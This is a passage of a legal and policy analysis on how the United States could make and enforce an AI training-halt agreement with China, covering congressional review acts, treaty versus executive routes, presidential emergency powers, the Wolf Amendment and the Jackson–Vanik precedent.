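Bob Corker of Tennessee, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, was one of the seven who did not sign. He wanted a vote in Congress and needed Democrats to get it. His bill had 21 co-sponsors from both parties, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group. When Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, tried to rush the bill to the floor after a speech to Congress by Israel's prime minister, the Democratic co-sponsors revolted and he backed down. The Senate passed a revised version in May by 98 votes to 1, with Cotton opposed.

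The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* covers any agreement about Iran's nuclear programme that commits the United States to act, "regardless of whether it is legally binding or not". Obama therefore couldn't avoid the Act by calling the deal a political commitment.

1. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president sends Congress the text and every annex. He must certify that it serves American security, and the secretary of state must report on whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance. The report has to assume that Iran will use every means of concealment the agreement does not forbid.
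2. Congress has 30 days to review the agreement, or 60 if it arrived between 10 July and 7 September 2015. The president may not ease the sanctions that Congress imposed during that time.
3. Congress can pass a resolution approving the agreement, pass one disapproving it, or do nothing. Only disapproval stops the president from easing sanctions.
4. If Congress disapproves, the president can veto the resolution. The sanctions stay frozen for up to 12 days while he decides and 10 more after a veto, so that Congress can try to override it with two-thirds of each house.

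Obama sent the deal to Congress on 19 July 2015, which gave Congress until 17 September to pass a resolution disapproving it. The Senate had no special procedure for the resolution, so senators who opposed it could filibuster (Congressional Research Service, *Procedures for Congressional Action*, 2015). On 10 September, 58 senators voted to end debate, two short of the 60 needed. They were 54 Republicans and four Democrats, including Chuck Schumer (Arms Control Association, *Measure to Disapprove Iran Deal Blocked in Senate*). Two more attempts to end debate failed by 56 to 42, the last on 17 September.

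The House could not stop the deal alone, and its two votes opposing the agreement had no legal effect. It rejected a resolution of approval by 269 votes to 162. Ballotpedia's *Iran nuclear agreement* records the other vote, in which the House declared by 245 to 186 that Obama had not sent all the required documents.

Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, but under the review act the same number could save an agreement by sustaining the president's veto. Obama had the support of 42, so he didn't need to use his veto. The act shifted the two-thirds requirement to opponents, who needed 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto.

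This reversal would make a large difference in the Senate that meets in January. A Democratic president's AI treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes. If the same agreement went through a review act like Corker's, all 44 Republicans would need 16 Democrats to join them to force a vote on disapproval and 23 to override a veto. If Trump made an agreement under such an act, Democratic opponents would need 4 Republicans to force the vote and 11 to override.

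Congress cannot give itself an easier veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a congressional measure has no legal force unless it goes to the president for signature. States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026) noted this ruling when both houses voted in June to end the current war with Iran, using a kind of resolution that never goes to the president. By late July, American airstrikes were again taking place every night.

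Other review laws follow the same pattern. Trump sent Congress a civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia on 24 August, and it takes effect after 14 December 2026 unless both houses vote to stop it. *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* (WPXI) reported that a resolution against the deal needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but aides in both parties doubted Congress could override a veto.

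No such law covers AI, and one would be less useful there. Corker's act worked because the United States was offering something the president already had the power to give. In an AI deal, the president could offer chip licences under existing powers, until the new defence bill takes some of those powers away. But no law lets the president make American companies stop training larger models, and that would still be true if Congress let a review period for such a promise expire without voting.

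### The withdrawal of 2018 and the memorandum of 2026

Trump campaigned against the Iran deal in 2016. The review act required the president to certify Iran's compliance every 90 days, and Trump did so twice. In October 2017 he refused, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran had stayed within the deal's limits. His refusal opened a 60-day period in which congressional leaders could introduce a bill to restore the sanctions. The act limits Senate debate on such a bill to ten hours, so Democrats could not have filibustered it. Republicans controlled both houses but didn't pass one.

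On 8 May 2018 Trump ended American participation himself. He stopped renewing the sanctions waivers, which lasted only a few months at a time, and ordered the sanctions back over the next 180 days. The other governments stayed in the deal. Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, and President Biden later tried and failed to negotiate an American return. The 47 senators had been right about how easily a successor could leave. An AI agreement could end the same way even if China kept its promises.

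Trump later made his own agreement with Iran. He went to war with the country on 28 February 2026, and on 14 June he announced a memorandum of understanding to end the war. Gibson Dunn's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, described it as a political framework and said many of its promises would need further executive action and, in some cases, new laws. The administration sent the text to Congress on 18 June. Four days later the Treasury paused sanctions on Iranian oil, although the review act freezes such relief for 30 days. This timeline comes from FDD's *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026), published by a think tank that favours pressure on Tehran. According to Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026), the administration also left out the required report and certification.

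Republicans disagreed about whether Congress should have a say. Josh Hawley called the memorandum a "template for further negotiations" and doubted that Congress had a role (Jewish Insider, *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress*, 2026). Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who had signed the 2015 letter, accepted the preliminary memorandum but said lawmakers would have to vote on a final deal for it to be more than a political agreement (Roll Call, *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*, 2026). Bridgeman (2026), in *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*, argued that the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) should be repealed because the alternatives were to prolong a disastrous war or to ignore the law.

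Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, concluded in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* that Trump had no authority to issue the waivers. But Semafor's *Can the US waive sanctions on Iranian oil* reported that he thought a lawsuit would probably fail anyway, because few people would have *standing*, the right to sue based on a concrete injury. Justice Department lawyers had drafted a memo supporting the waivers. The truce had effectively collapsed by about 9 July, according to Reuters' *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*, so the dispute ended before the 30 days were up.

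A president can therefore do a good deal without being stopped when he is giving a benefit to a foreign government. With AI limits, he would be taking something from American companies. Any company ordered to stop a training run would have standing to sue and very good lawyers, so a court would soon have to decide whether the order was legal.

### Are AI models or chips "armaments"?

A 1961 law could stop a president from making a binding AI agreement on his own authority. The law, now 22 U.S.C. § 2573, forbids any action under an act of Congress that would oblige the country to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments of the United States" without a treaty or further legislation. Nixon sent the SALT I Interim Agreement to both houses because of this law. Congress narrowed it in 1994 to cover only "militarily significant" limits.

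The section doesn't define armaments. A chatbot sold to the public is not a weapon in any ordinary sense. The Commerce Department controls exports of AI chips as goods with both civilian and military uses, while the State Department handles weapons exports. A nearby section on arms control reports lists "armaments, ammunition, implements of war, or military facilities" separately from programmes involving "technology with potential military application". That suggests Congress did not consider every militarily useful technology an armament, but the second category also includes some weapons systems, so the distinction isn't clear.

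A halt that applied to the Pentagon would be harder to defend, because a ban on new models would limit what the armed forces could have. An exception for narrow military systems would help, but officials would still have to promise not to build a general system that many of them expect to decide wars.

The president would also be in an awkward position in court, because he would justify a halt by saying that superintelligence is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but would have to argue that it isn't an armament to avoid this law. His opponents would have to argue that it is an armament while disputing that it is so dangerous, but they could quote the president's own statements as evidence that it is one.

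The law restricts actions taken under an act of Congress, so government lawyers could also argue that it doesn't reach a deal based only on the president's constitutional powers. Or they could argue that a political commitment does not "obligate" the United States at all. The second argument is probably stronger. It would protect a summit promise like the one Trump described in Shenzhen, but the government would have to concede that the promise has no legal force.

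The 2022 reporting rules would require the administration to tell Congress about most written deals, whatever their form. They exempt non-binding instruments made under the Pentagon's or the intelligence agencies' own statutory powers, so the foreign affairs committees might never learn through them of an understanding between defence ministries on military AI. The rules only require the administration to inform Congress, which would need to pass another law to stop the president from carrying out a deal.

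### When a treaty needs another law

Even a treaty might not bind an AI company, and *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the case that best explains why. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him that he could ask his consulate for help, which a treaty required it to do. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and those of about 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused. In 2008 the Supreme Court sided with the state by six votes to three, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The majority accepted that the United States had an international obligation, but held that the treaties behind it were non-self-executing and that only Congress, not the president alone, could turn them into domestic law.

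If the Senate consented to a treaty requiring the United States to prevent training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the president still could not, on the reasoning in *Medellín*, order a laboratory to stop a run on the treaty's authority alone. Negotiators could try to write a self-executing treaty, but most lawyers think a treaty alone cannot create crimes or authorize spending, and a halt would need penalties and paid inspectors.

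The Senate consented to the ban on chemical weapons in April 1997. Congress did not pass the law requiring American chemical companies to file declarations and admit inspectors until October 1998, and the first inspections of commercial plants took place only in 2000. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A three-year delay would defeat an AI halt, since companies could train several generations of models before the first inspector arrived. If Congress copied the right of refusal and China claimed the same right, neither side could rely on the inspections.

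Presidents have occasionally used executive agreements to change the rights of private Americans. In January 1981 Jimmy Carter ended the hostage crisis with Iran through an agreement that moved claims against Iran from American courts to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, largely because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle claims with foreign governments. Congress has no comparable history of letting presidents shut down private research.

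### Could a president stop a training run?

Without a new law, the president would have to use an existing one in a new way. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets him direct materials and facilities to national defence. Biden used a different part of it in 2023 to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump cancelled that requirement. A president could try to assign the largest clusters of chips to safety research or military work, leaving fewer chips to train new models. But no president has used the act to ban a kind of research. It also restricts the president's control over ordinary civilian markets, and Congress has to keep renewing it.

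The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. AI laboratories have foreign investors and use chips made in Taiwan, which would give government lawyers an initial argument for applying the act to them. But the emergency must come largely from abroad, so the act is a poor basis for an order against an American company's own experiment. The act also exempts the exchange of information, and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020.

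Under US export controls, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States counts as an export. The Commerce Department could use this rule to make it hard for laboratories to employ many of their researchers on a new model, but it could not forbid the Americans on the team from finishing it.

A company would challenge any such order in court within days, and its best precedent would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, though no statute allowed it. A judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling on 2 June. Companies could also cite a more recent principle, that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. The Court applied it in 2022 to limits on power plants, and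 a halt to the development of general AI would plainly be such a decision.

A president might still get a pause of weeks or months by asking AI companies for one. OpenAI has already paused some training on its own, and the government can threaten to withhold contracts, as Hegseth did with Anthropic. A company that stops voluntarily has nothing to sue over. A voluntary pause could be enough to match a short pause in China during a crisis, as long as no company held out, but it wouldn't support a halt that had to last for years.

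A law like the Sanders–Casar bill would remove the main objection, that the president had no authority. Companies would then have to rely on constitutional arguments. They could claim that training a model is a form of speech, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Judges have more often allowed rules aimed at what software does than rules aimed at what it expresses, and a limit on computing power would be aimed at what software does. Companies could also demand compensation for lost property, but in 1887 the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas did not have to compensate brewers whose breweries lost most of their value when the state banned alcohol. Inspectors would probably need a warrant if an owner refused them entry, and the chemical weapons law already provides for such warrants.

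My own reading of these precedents isn't a prediction of how today's Court would rule.

### Which route binds, and who can undo it

The table assumes that the agreement contains a halt on large training runs.

| Route | Votes needed | Force on companies | Who can end it, and how fast | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Probably none until Congress passes a law | The president, after the notice period, often six months | ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 |
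| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house, and in practice 60 senators | Full, if the same law contains the rules | The president can probably leave after notice, but only Congress can repeal the rules | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None, unless the limits count as armaments | Little beyond existing laws | Any president, after whatever notice it requires | Hostage agreement with Iran, 1981 |
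| Political commitment | None, or two-thirds of each house to stop it over a veto where a review act applies | None beyond existing laws | Any president, the same day | Iran nuclear deal, 2015–2018 |

### Do treaties last longer?

American treaties seem to last longer than agreements made without a Senate vote. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted almost 30 years, and the INF Treaty, which banned medium-range missiles, lasted 31. The United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three years. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that opposed Trump's memorandum, concluded that only a treaty could prevent the next president from reversing an Iran agreement as Trump did in 2018.

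But presidents have also withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved. On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice that the US was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because he wanted to build missile defences that it prohibited. The treaty ended the following June. Thirty-two members of the House sued, but a judge dismissed the case. In 2019 Trump left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Neither president asked the Senate to approve the withdrawal. The Supreme Court had already declined to intervene in 1979, when senators challenged Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan.

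Congress has tried to make it harder for presidents to leave treaties. A 2019 law required 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. The Trump administration ignored the requirement and left the treaty in November 2020. A stronger 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio sponsored the law, which has not been tested in court.

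The two missile treaties may also have lasted more because of their broad support than because of their legal form. Presidents mostly submit treaties that large majorities already like, and Nixon's and Reagan's had almost no opponents. An unpopular deal that passed as a treaty by one vote would not have that support. Unratified limits can last too. Reagan disliked SALT II, which the Senate never approved, yet he kept American forces broadly within its limits until 1986 because he saw some advantage in having Moscow do the same.

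The most useful protection for an AI deal would be a statute setting the limits on companies. A new president could then leave the agreement with China, but American companies would remain under the limits until both houses voted to lift them. A president could still postpone enforcing the statute, as Trump did with the TikTok law, so Congress could let state governments sue companies that broke the limits. The statute would also have to suspend the limits if China cheated, or few China hawks would vote for it, and someone would have to decide whether China had cheated.

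The notice period for withdrawal would need more care than in past treaties. Six months is about as long as a large training run might take, so a government could announce its withdrawal, prepare, and start training the day its obligations ended. A year's notice, with inspections continuing throughout, would give the other side time to respond.

Allies could penalize an American withdrawal from an AI agreement, which they failed to do when the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. European governments wanted to keep that deal alive, but their companies left Iran because they feared losing access to the American market. With AI, the United States also depends on Europe, because the most advanced chips need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If the Netherlands joined an agreement and promised to stop supplying any country that left, an American president would have to consider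 where the next generation of chips would come from. However, a Dutch government might not carry out that promise against the United States.

If the United States left a halt on AI training, China would also be free of it. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a separate agreement to cut nuclear warheads. When Trump left the Iran deal in 2018, he could hope that sanctions would force Iran into a better deal while the Europeans held it to the old one. If he or a successor left a halt, Chinese laboratories could resume training at the same time as American ones. That would deter a president who feared losing the race to Beijing, but not one who was sure of winning.

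## The Wolf Amendment and other laws against cooperation with China

American officials and engineers would have to work with Chinese ones for years to run a halt, whatever legal form the agreement took. Congress has been restricting that kind of work since 1999. The best-known restriction is the Wolf Amendment, a clause in the yearly spending laws that has kept NASA and the White House science office from cooperating with China since 2011. The science office defied the clause three weeks after it became law, and the resulting dispute is still the best guide to how far Congress can stop a president from working with Beijing.

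### What the amendment forbids

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote both agencies' budgets. He had long campaigned against religious persecution in China, and in 2008 he said that hackers there had broken into his office's computers. He expected Beijing to use joint projects to take American technology, and he asked the journal *Science* whether anyone would have run a joint programme with Stalin.

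His clause became law on 15 April 2011. The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) reprints it in full. The clause bars NASA and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from spending that year's money on any bilateral policy, programme, order or contract to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate" with China or a Chinese-owned company. It also bars NASA from paying to host official Chinese visitors. Only a later law that specifically authorises the activity can lift the ban.

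The clause does not apply to other departments. It covers only bilateral work, so NASA scientists may join projects in which China is one of several partners. In 2013, NASA wrongly turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference in California. It reversed the decision after Wolf told the agency that it had misread his law.

Congress added an exception in the next year's law and has since tightened that exception. In recent versions, an agency may go ahead if it consults the FBI and certifies to the appropriations committees, at least 30 days in advance, that the activity will not pass on technology or data with security or economic value. The agency must also certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights abuses.

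A clause in a spending law expires when the funding does, so Congress has to renew it every year. It has done so ever since, although Wolf retired in January 2015. The latest full-year law passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on 23 January 2026 (Kiraly and Koeppel, *NASA is funded. Now what?*, 2026). The ban in the bill also covers the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (*美眾院通過法案 禁售中戰略儲油、官員赴中需通報*, 2026). The Commerce Department, NASA and the foundation must also report to Congress every quarter on their officials' trips to China. A stopgap law keeps agencies running at 2026 levels until 11 December (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026), and such laws normally carry over the old conditions.

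### The $3,500 dispute

In May 2011 John Holdren, the director of OSTP, met China's science minister in Washington to press for changes to Chinese rules on procurement and intellectual property. He hosted a dinner for the Chinese delegation two days later and then spoke at a larger meeting run by the Treasury and the State Department. OSTP put the cost of these events, including the time of nine employees, at about $3,500.

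Wolf asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether this was legal. That November, Thomas Armstrong, a GAO lawyer, told a House subcommittee that OSTP had broken Wolf's clause and therefore also the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided (Armstrong 2011, *Office of Science and Technology Policy*). OSTP did not deny that the clause covered the meetings but argued that the clause was unconstitutional. The GAO replied that it applies laws as written until a court strikes them down, and that it knew of no court that had considered this one.

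The Justice Department had reached the opposite conclusion in September. It argued that under the Constitution only the president may speak for the country in talks with foreign governments, so he may choose who represents him, and Congress may not use its control of spending to take that choice from him. Because he could not negotiate without preparation, the department extended this protection to staff work, travel, interpreters, and even the dinner and small gifts. It assumed, however, that Congress had given the agency some money for such purposes in general.

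The department also acknowledged that Congress may restrict how an agreement is carried out once the president has negotiated it, unless the work is itself diplomatic. If OSTP and China had agreed on energy-efficiency targets, for example, Congress could refuse to pay for a conference on how American businesses should meet them. But it could not stop officials from studying how well the agreement was working to prepare for the next round of talks.

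No court ever ruled on the dispute. SpaceNews reported that Wolf asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account", but the department's own lawyers had approved the meetings and it brought no case. The House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting OSTP's budget from about $6.6 million to $3 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Chastise, Cut OSTP Because of China Dealings*, a cut about a thousand times the cost of the meetings. The final law gave the office $4.5 million and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2012), repeated the ban in similar form.

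### Who could join an AI delegation

The clause does not cover the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Treasury leads it. The senior AI official the clause does restrict is Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP and signed Trump's AI Action Plan. He could take part if he certified his trip 30 days ahead, which would be difficult for a meeting called at short notice. Trump could instead name him as his representative and rely on the 2011 opinion. Opponents would then cite a 2015 Supreme Court decision that ruled for the president in a dispute over passports but did not accept that his power over foreign relations is unlimited.

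The clause doesn't cover the government's AI testers at CAISI, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, though the quarterly reports would include their trips to China. The Justice Department's distinction between negotiating an agreement and carrying it out matters more for them. Its opinion treated a group of outside experts who monitored whether commitments were "being observed in practice" as part of diplomacy, to the extent that their findings informed the talks. Officials who checked Chinese chip declarations could claim the same protection, but officials who licensed American training runs could not, because they would be enforcing domestic rules.

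Holdren's experience suggests that Congress would allow the trip and punish the agency afterwards. A Democratic majority that wanted an AI agreement would have no reason to punish it. A Republican majority elected in 2028 or later might, and could also add the Treasury and the Commerce Department to the list in Wolf's clause.

### Soldiers, scientists and investors

Congress passed the oldest of these limits in 1999, as part of the defence act for 2000. That same year, a House committee accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs. The act bars the defence secretary from authorising contact that would create a security risk by exposing the Chinese military to any of twelve subjects. These include nuclear operations, surveillance, experiments in new ways of fighting, and access to Defense Department laboratories. Rescue and humanitarian work is exempt.

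The two militaries have still held talks under this law because the secretary decides what counts as a risk. Officers could discuss what Trump and Xi meant in Shenzhen by human involvement in military operations. It would be much harder to defend showing Chinese officers how human approval works in American targeting software, although a serious check on the promise would require it.

The main framework for scientific cooperation is a 1979 agreement that Washington and Beijing renewed for decades. It named OSTP as the American coordinator, so Wolf's clause restricted the office in charge of the American side. The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments revived it that December for five years, backdated to August. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which Washington defines to include AI. A joint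 project on AI verification would therefore need its own agreement. The president made the 1979 agreement without Congress and could make another the same way.

University researchers face pressure from both the Pentagon and members of Congress. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that audits of 30 universities had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions" over their foreign ties, according to a release published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. Senator Charles Grassley and Representative John Moolenaar had already asked NASA and the FBI about a 2024 paper whose authors all came from Stanford or Chinese institutions. The paper credited both a NASA grant and a Chinese supercomputing centre. IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research* reports that they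 wanted to know whether anyone had sought a waiver. Such letters may lead researchers to drop Chinese co-authors whom the law allows.

In May, the White House budget office proposed a much wider ban, which would stop anyone from using a federal grant for "a bilateral or multilateral collaboration" with a covered country (Inside Government Contracts, *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework*, 2026). The American Institute of Physics points out that this goes well beyond the Wolf Amendment, which does not restrict multilateral projects. The draft drew nearly half a million public comments. The Washington Post analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88 percent negative, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists*, 2026).

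Congress then froze the rule until 11 December in the stopgap, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. The votes are weak evidence of Congress's views on China, because the stopgap also kept the government open and the rule would give political appointees more control over all grants.

A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from financing certain Chinese AI companies, including those developing models above the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Congress later wrote investment limits into law, and the Treasury proposed a new rule under that law on 22 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). These limits would not stop inspections, but they could block a joint company that would make tamper-proof monitoring equipment for Chinese data centres.

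### Bills that would go further

Josh Hawley introduced the strictest bill in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. It would also forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with a wide range of Chinese institutions. The bill has never left committee. Hawley now also wants binding rules for American laboratories, so he might accept an exception for research on safety and inspection, but his bill has none.

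Of such measures, Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act came closest to passing. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers with recent ties to hostile foreign institutions. The House included it in the defence bill for 2026, but negotiators dropped it in December 2025 after universities objected. In the unfinished 2027 defence bill, the chip measures would bear most directly on an AI deal.

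Two other bills would make Wolf's clause permanent or nearly so. The Frank Wolf Space Security Act would keep the ban and its waiver, according to PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*, but has only been introduced. A NASA bill that a Senate committee approved in March would bar the agency from cooperating with China in any way, according to Jalopnik's *Senate Lays Out Its Biggest Plans For NASA In Years*. Both bills expire on 3 January unless they pass first. Permanence might matter less than it seems, since the yearly clause has already lasted as long as the strict satellite rule did before Congress loosened it.

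### Did keeping China out of space work?

Wolf's question about Stalin is awkward because the United States did run joint programmes with Stalin's successors. In 1972 Nixon signed a space agreement with the Soviet Union, and three years later an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. Reagan let the agreement lapse in 1982 in response to martial law in Poland, then signed a new one in 1987.

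Soviet intelligence systematically used scientific delegations in the exchanges to acquire technology. Gus Weiss, who worked on technology theft in Reagan's White House, later described a Soviet visitor to a Boeing plant who had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Wolf had reason to expect China to use its delegations the same way.

But technical exchange also made arms control possible. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later the two governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site with its own instruments. That work contributed to the new verification rules that helped the two 1970s testing treaties win Senate approval in 1990. Hawley's bill would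 make it illegal for a private American group like the Council to study AI in China.

China's space program since 2011 shows little sign that exclusion held it back. China has kept a crew on its own space station, Tiangong, since 2022, and in 2024 it brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) notes that Tiangong could become the only permanently crewed station in orbit if the International Space Station retires around 2030 without a successor. Beijing approved its plan for a station in 1992, well before the Wolf Amendment, and China had never been a partner in the international one, so the article's headline is wrong to suggest that China built Tiangong because of the amendment.

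The ban also did not visibly improve human rights in China, which began its mass detentions in Xinjiang years after the law passed. It may have prevented some theft of technology, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies could measure that, and hackers can steal technology without a joint programme. In Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, officials were still arguing, almost 15 years after the law passed, over whether to repeal it.

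Some contact between NASA and China has continued under the Wolf Amendment, including on safety. In 2021 NASA exchanged orbital data with China to keep their spacecraft around Mars from colliding. In 2023 it told Congress that researchers with NASA grants could apply to study Chinese Moon samples, and China lent some to two American universities in 2025. An AI incident channel would pass the same certification test fairly easily, because a warning can be narrow and obviously useful. Joint work on verification would be harder to approve, because it would involve sharing how American chips and data centres operate, and an agency could hardly certify that this carried no risk.

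### Which laws a halt would meet

| Step | Law in the way | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the text | Wolf clause, if OSTP takes part | OSTP by certifying, or the president by relying on the 2011 opinion |
| Government engineers building verification tools with Chinese ones | Export controls; the science agreement leaves out AI | Commerce Department for licences; the president for a new agreement |
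| University researchers helping them | Wolf clause for some grants; the budget office's rule, if it takes effect | The agency by certifying; the budget office or Congress |
| Chinese inspectors in commercial data centres | Export controls; no law gives them a right to enter | Commerce Department for licences; Congress for entry |
| Chinese military inspectors at Pentagon sites | Defence act for 2000 | The defense secretary in part; otherwise Congress |
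| American inspectors in China | Export controls on their equipment; travel reports for some agencies | Commerce Department |

The president or his appointees could clear most of these obstacles without a vote, so existing law would do little to keep a willing administration from preparing a halt. Access to the nuclear weapons laboratories would be harder to arrange. They have more experience than any other American institution in checking another country's weapons, but a 2024 law closes them to Chinese citizens unless the energy secretary grants a waiver, and the 2026 spending law bars Chinese and Russian citizens from weapons production sites. Joint teams would probably have to meet somewhere else, perhaps in a third country.

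Congress would have to provide money for a halt and authorise access to private buildings. An act approving the halt could do both, and it could also satisfy Wolf's clause by specifically authorising the cooperation. But the authorisation counts only if it is enacted after the spending act that contains the clause. If Congress approved a halt in the spring of 2027 and then renewed the clause that autumn in its usual words, the approval would predate the new ban. NASA and OSTP could then lose their permission even if no senator had voted against the halt. To prevent this, the appropriations committees would have to drop the clause or write an exception into it every year while the halt lasted.

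## The Jackson–Vanik amendment and linkage to Taiwan, human rights and trade

The Wolf Amendment restricts cooperation with China in general. Members of Congress can also attach demands to a specific agreement, even ones with little connection to its subject. This is a form of *linkage*, which makes an agreement depend on the other side's conduct on a different matter.

Presidents use linkage to gain on one issue by offering or withholding something on another. In February 1969 Richard Nixon wrote to his secretaries of state and defence that Moscow could not expect cooperation in one area while exploiting tension elsewhere, and he hoped Moscow's interest in arms talks would lead it to help end the Vietnam War. Congress can use linkage to hold up an agreement the president has already negotiated until the other country meets a condition. Both uses require the rival to give something extra,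 whereas a side payment goes to Americans. The State Department's Office of the Historian describes both superpowers in the mid-1970s as trying to link arms, trade, emigration and the Middle East to their own advantage, while Congress increasingly limited what Henry Kissinger could do.

### How an emigration tax stopped a trade agreement

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began requiring educated citizens who wanted to emigrate to repay the cost of their schooling. According to Pregelj's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (2005), the fee could reach several tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews hoping to move to Israel or the United States. Nixon and Kissinger were then finishing a trade agreement with Moscow that would give Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, meaning the ordinary tariffs that most countries already paid. The two governments signed it in October, but the lower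 tariffs needed an act of Congress.

Senator Henry Jackson, the Democratic hawk who had demanded equal limits after SALT I, and Representative Charles Vanik, an Ohio Democrat, had introduced their condition a few days earlier. A communist country could not get ordinary tariffs, American government credits or a trade agreement if it denied its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal tax for leaving. The president could waive the condition if he reported that a waiver would promote freer emigration and that the other government had given him assurances.

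Moscow stopped collecting the fees before the end of 1972, but Jackson kept the condition and demanded freer emigration in general. The House backed the condition 319 to 80 in December 1973, and the Senate backed it 88 to 0 a year later.

Kissinger had to negotiate with Jackson as well as with the Soviet government to save the trade bill. In letters they exchanged on 18 October 1974, Kissinger described Soviet assurances that officials would not obstruct or punish people who applied to emigrate, and Jackson replied that he would treat 60,000 visas a year as the minimum. In return for the assurances, Jackson accepted a waiver for an 18-month trial. He then announced the compromise to reporters at the White House.

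Eight days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, handed Kissinger a letter that rejected this account and predicted that fewer people would want to leave. Kissinger didn't mention the letter when he testified to the Senate Finance Committee on 3 December. Moscow published it on 18 December, while Kissinger was having breakfast with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1975) wrote in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* that an aide ran in with the text and Kissinger complained angrily that Moscow should have warned him.

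Congress passed the trade bill two days later anyway. In separate legislation, it capped government credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. In January 1975 Moscow refused to bring the trade agreement into force on these terms, which it considered interference in its domestic policy. The credit cap removed much of what Moscow stood to gain, so it is hard to blame Jackson alone for the agreement's failure.

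### What happened to the emigrants

The figures up to 1976 come from JTA's *Jackson-Vanik Measure Failed to Put Dent in U.S.-Soviet Trade*, a report by a Jewish news agency.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Relations with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 14,000 | Arms talks under way |
| 1972 | 31,500 | SALT I, then the emigration tax |
| 1973 | 33,500 | House votes for Jackson's condition |
| 1974 | 20,000 | Kissinger–Jackson letters; Senate vote |
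| 1975 | 13,000 | Moscow rejects the trade terms |
| 1976 | 14,000 | Condition in force |
| 1979 | about 51,000 | SALT II signed |
| 1986 | about 900 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Reykjavik |
| 1989 | about 71,000 | Two years after the INF Treaty |

Kissinger blamed Congress for the fall. In a speech that JTA reported, he accused it of acting "without subtlety or understanding of Soviet politics" and complained that other industrial countries had stepped in with credit. Jackson wanted Congress to hold firm.

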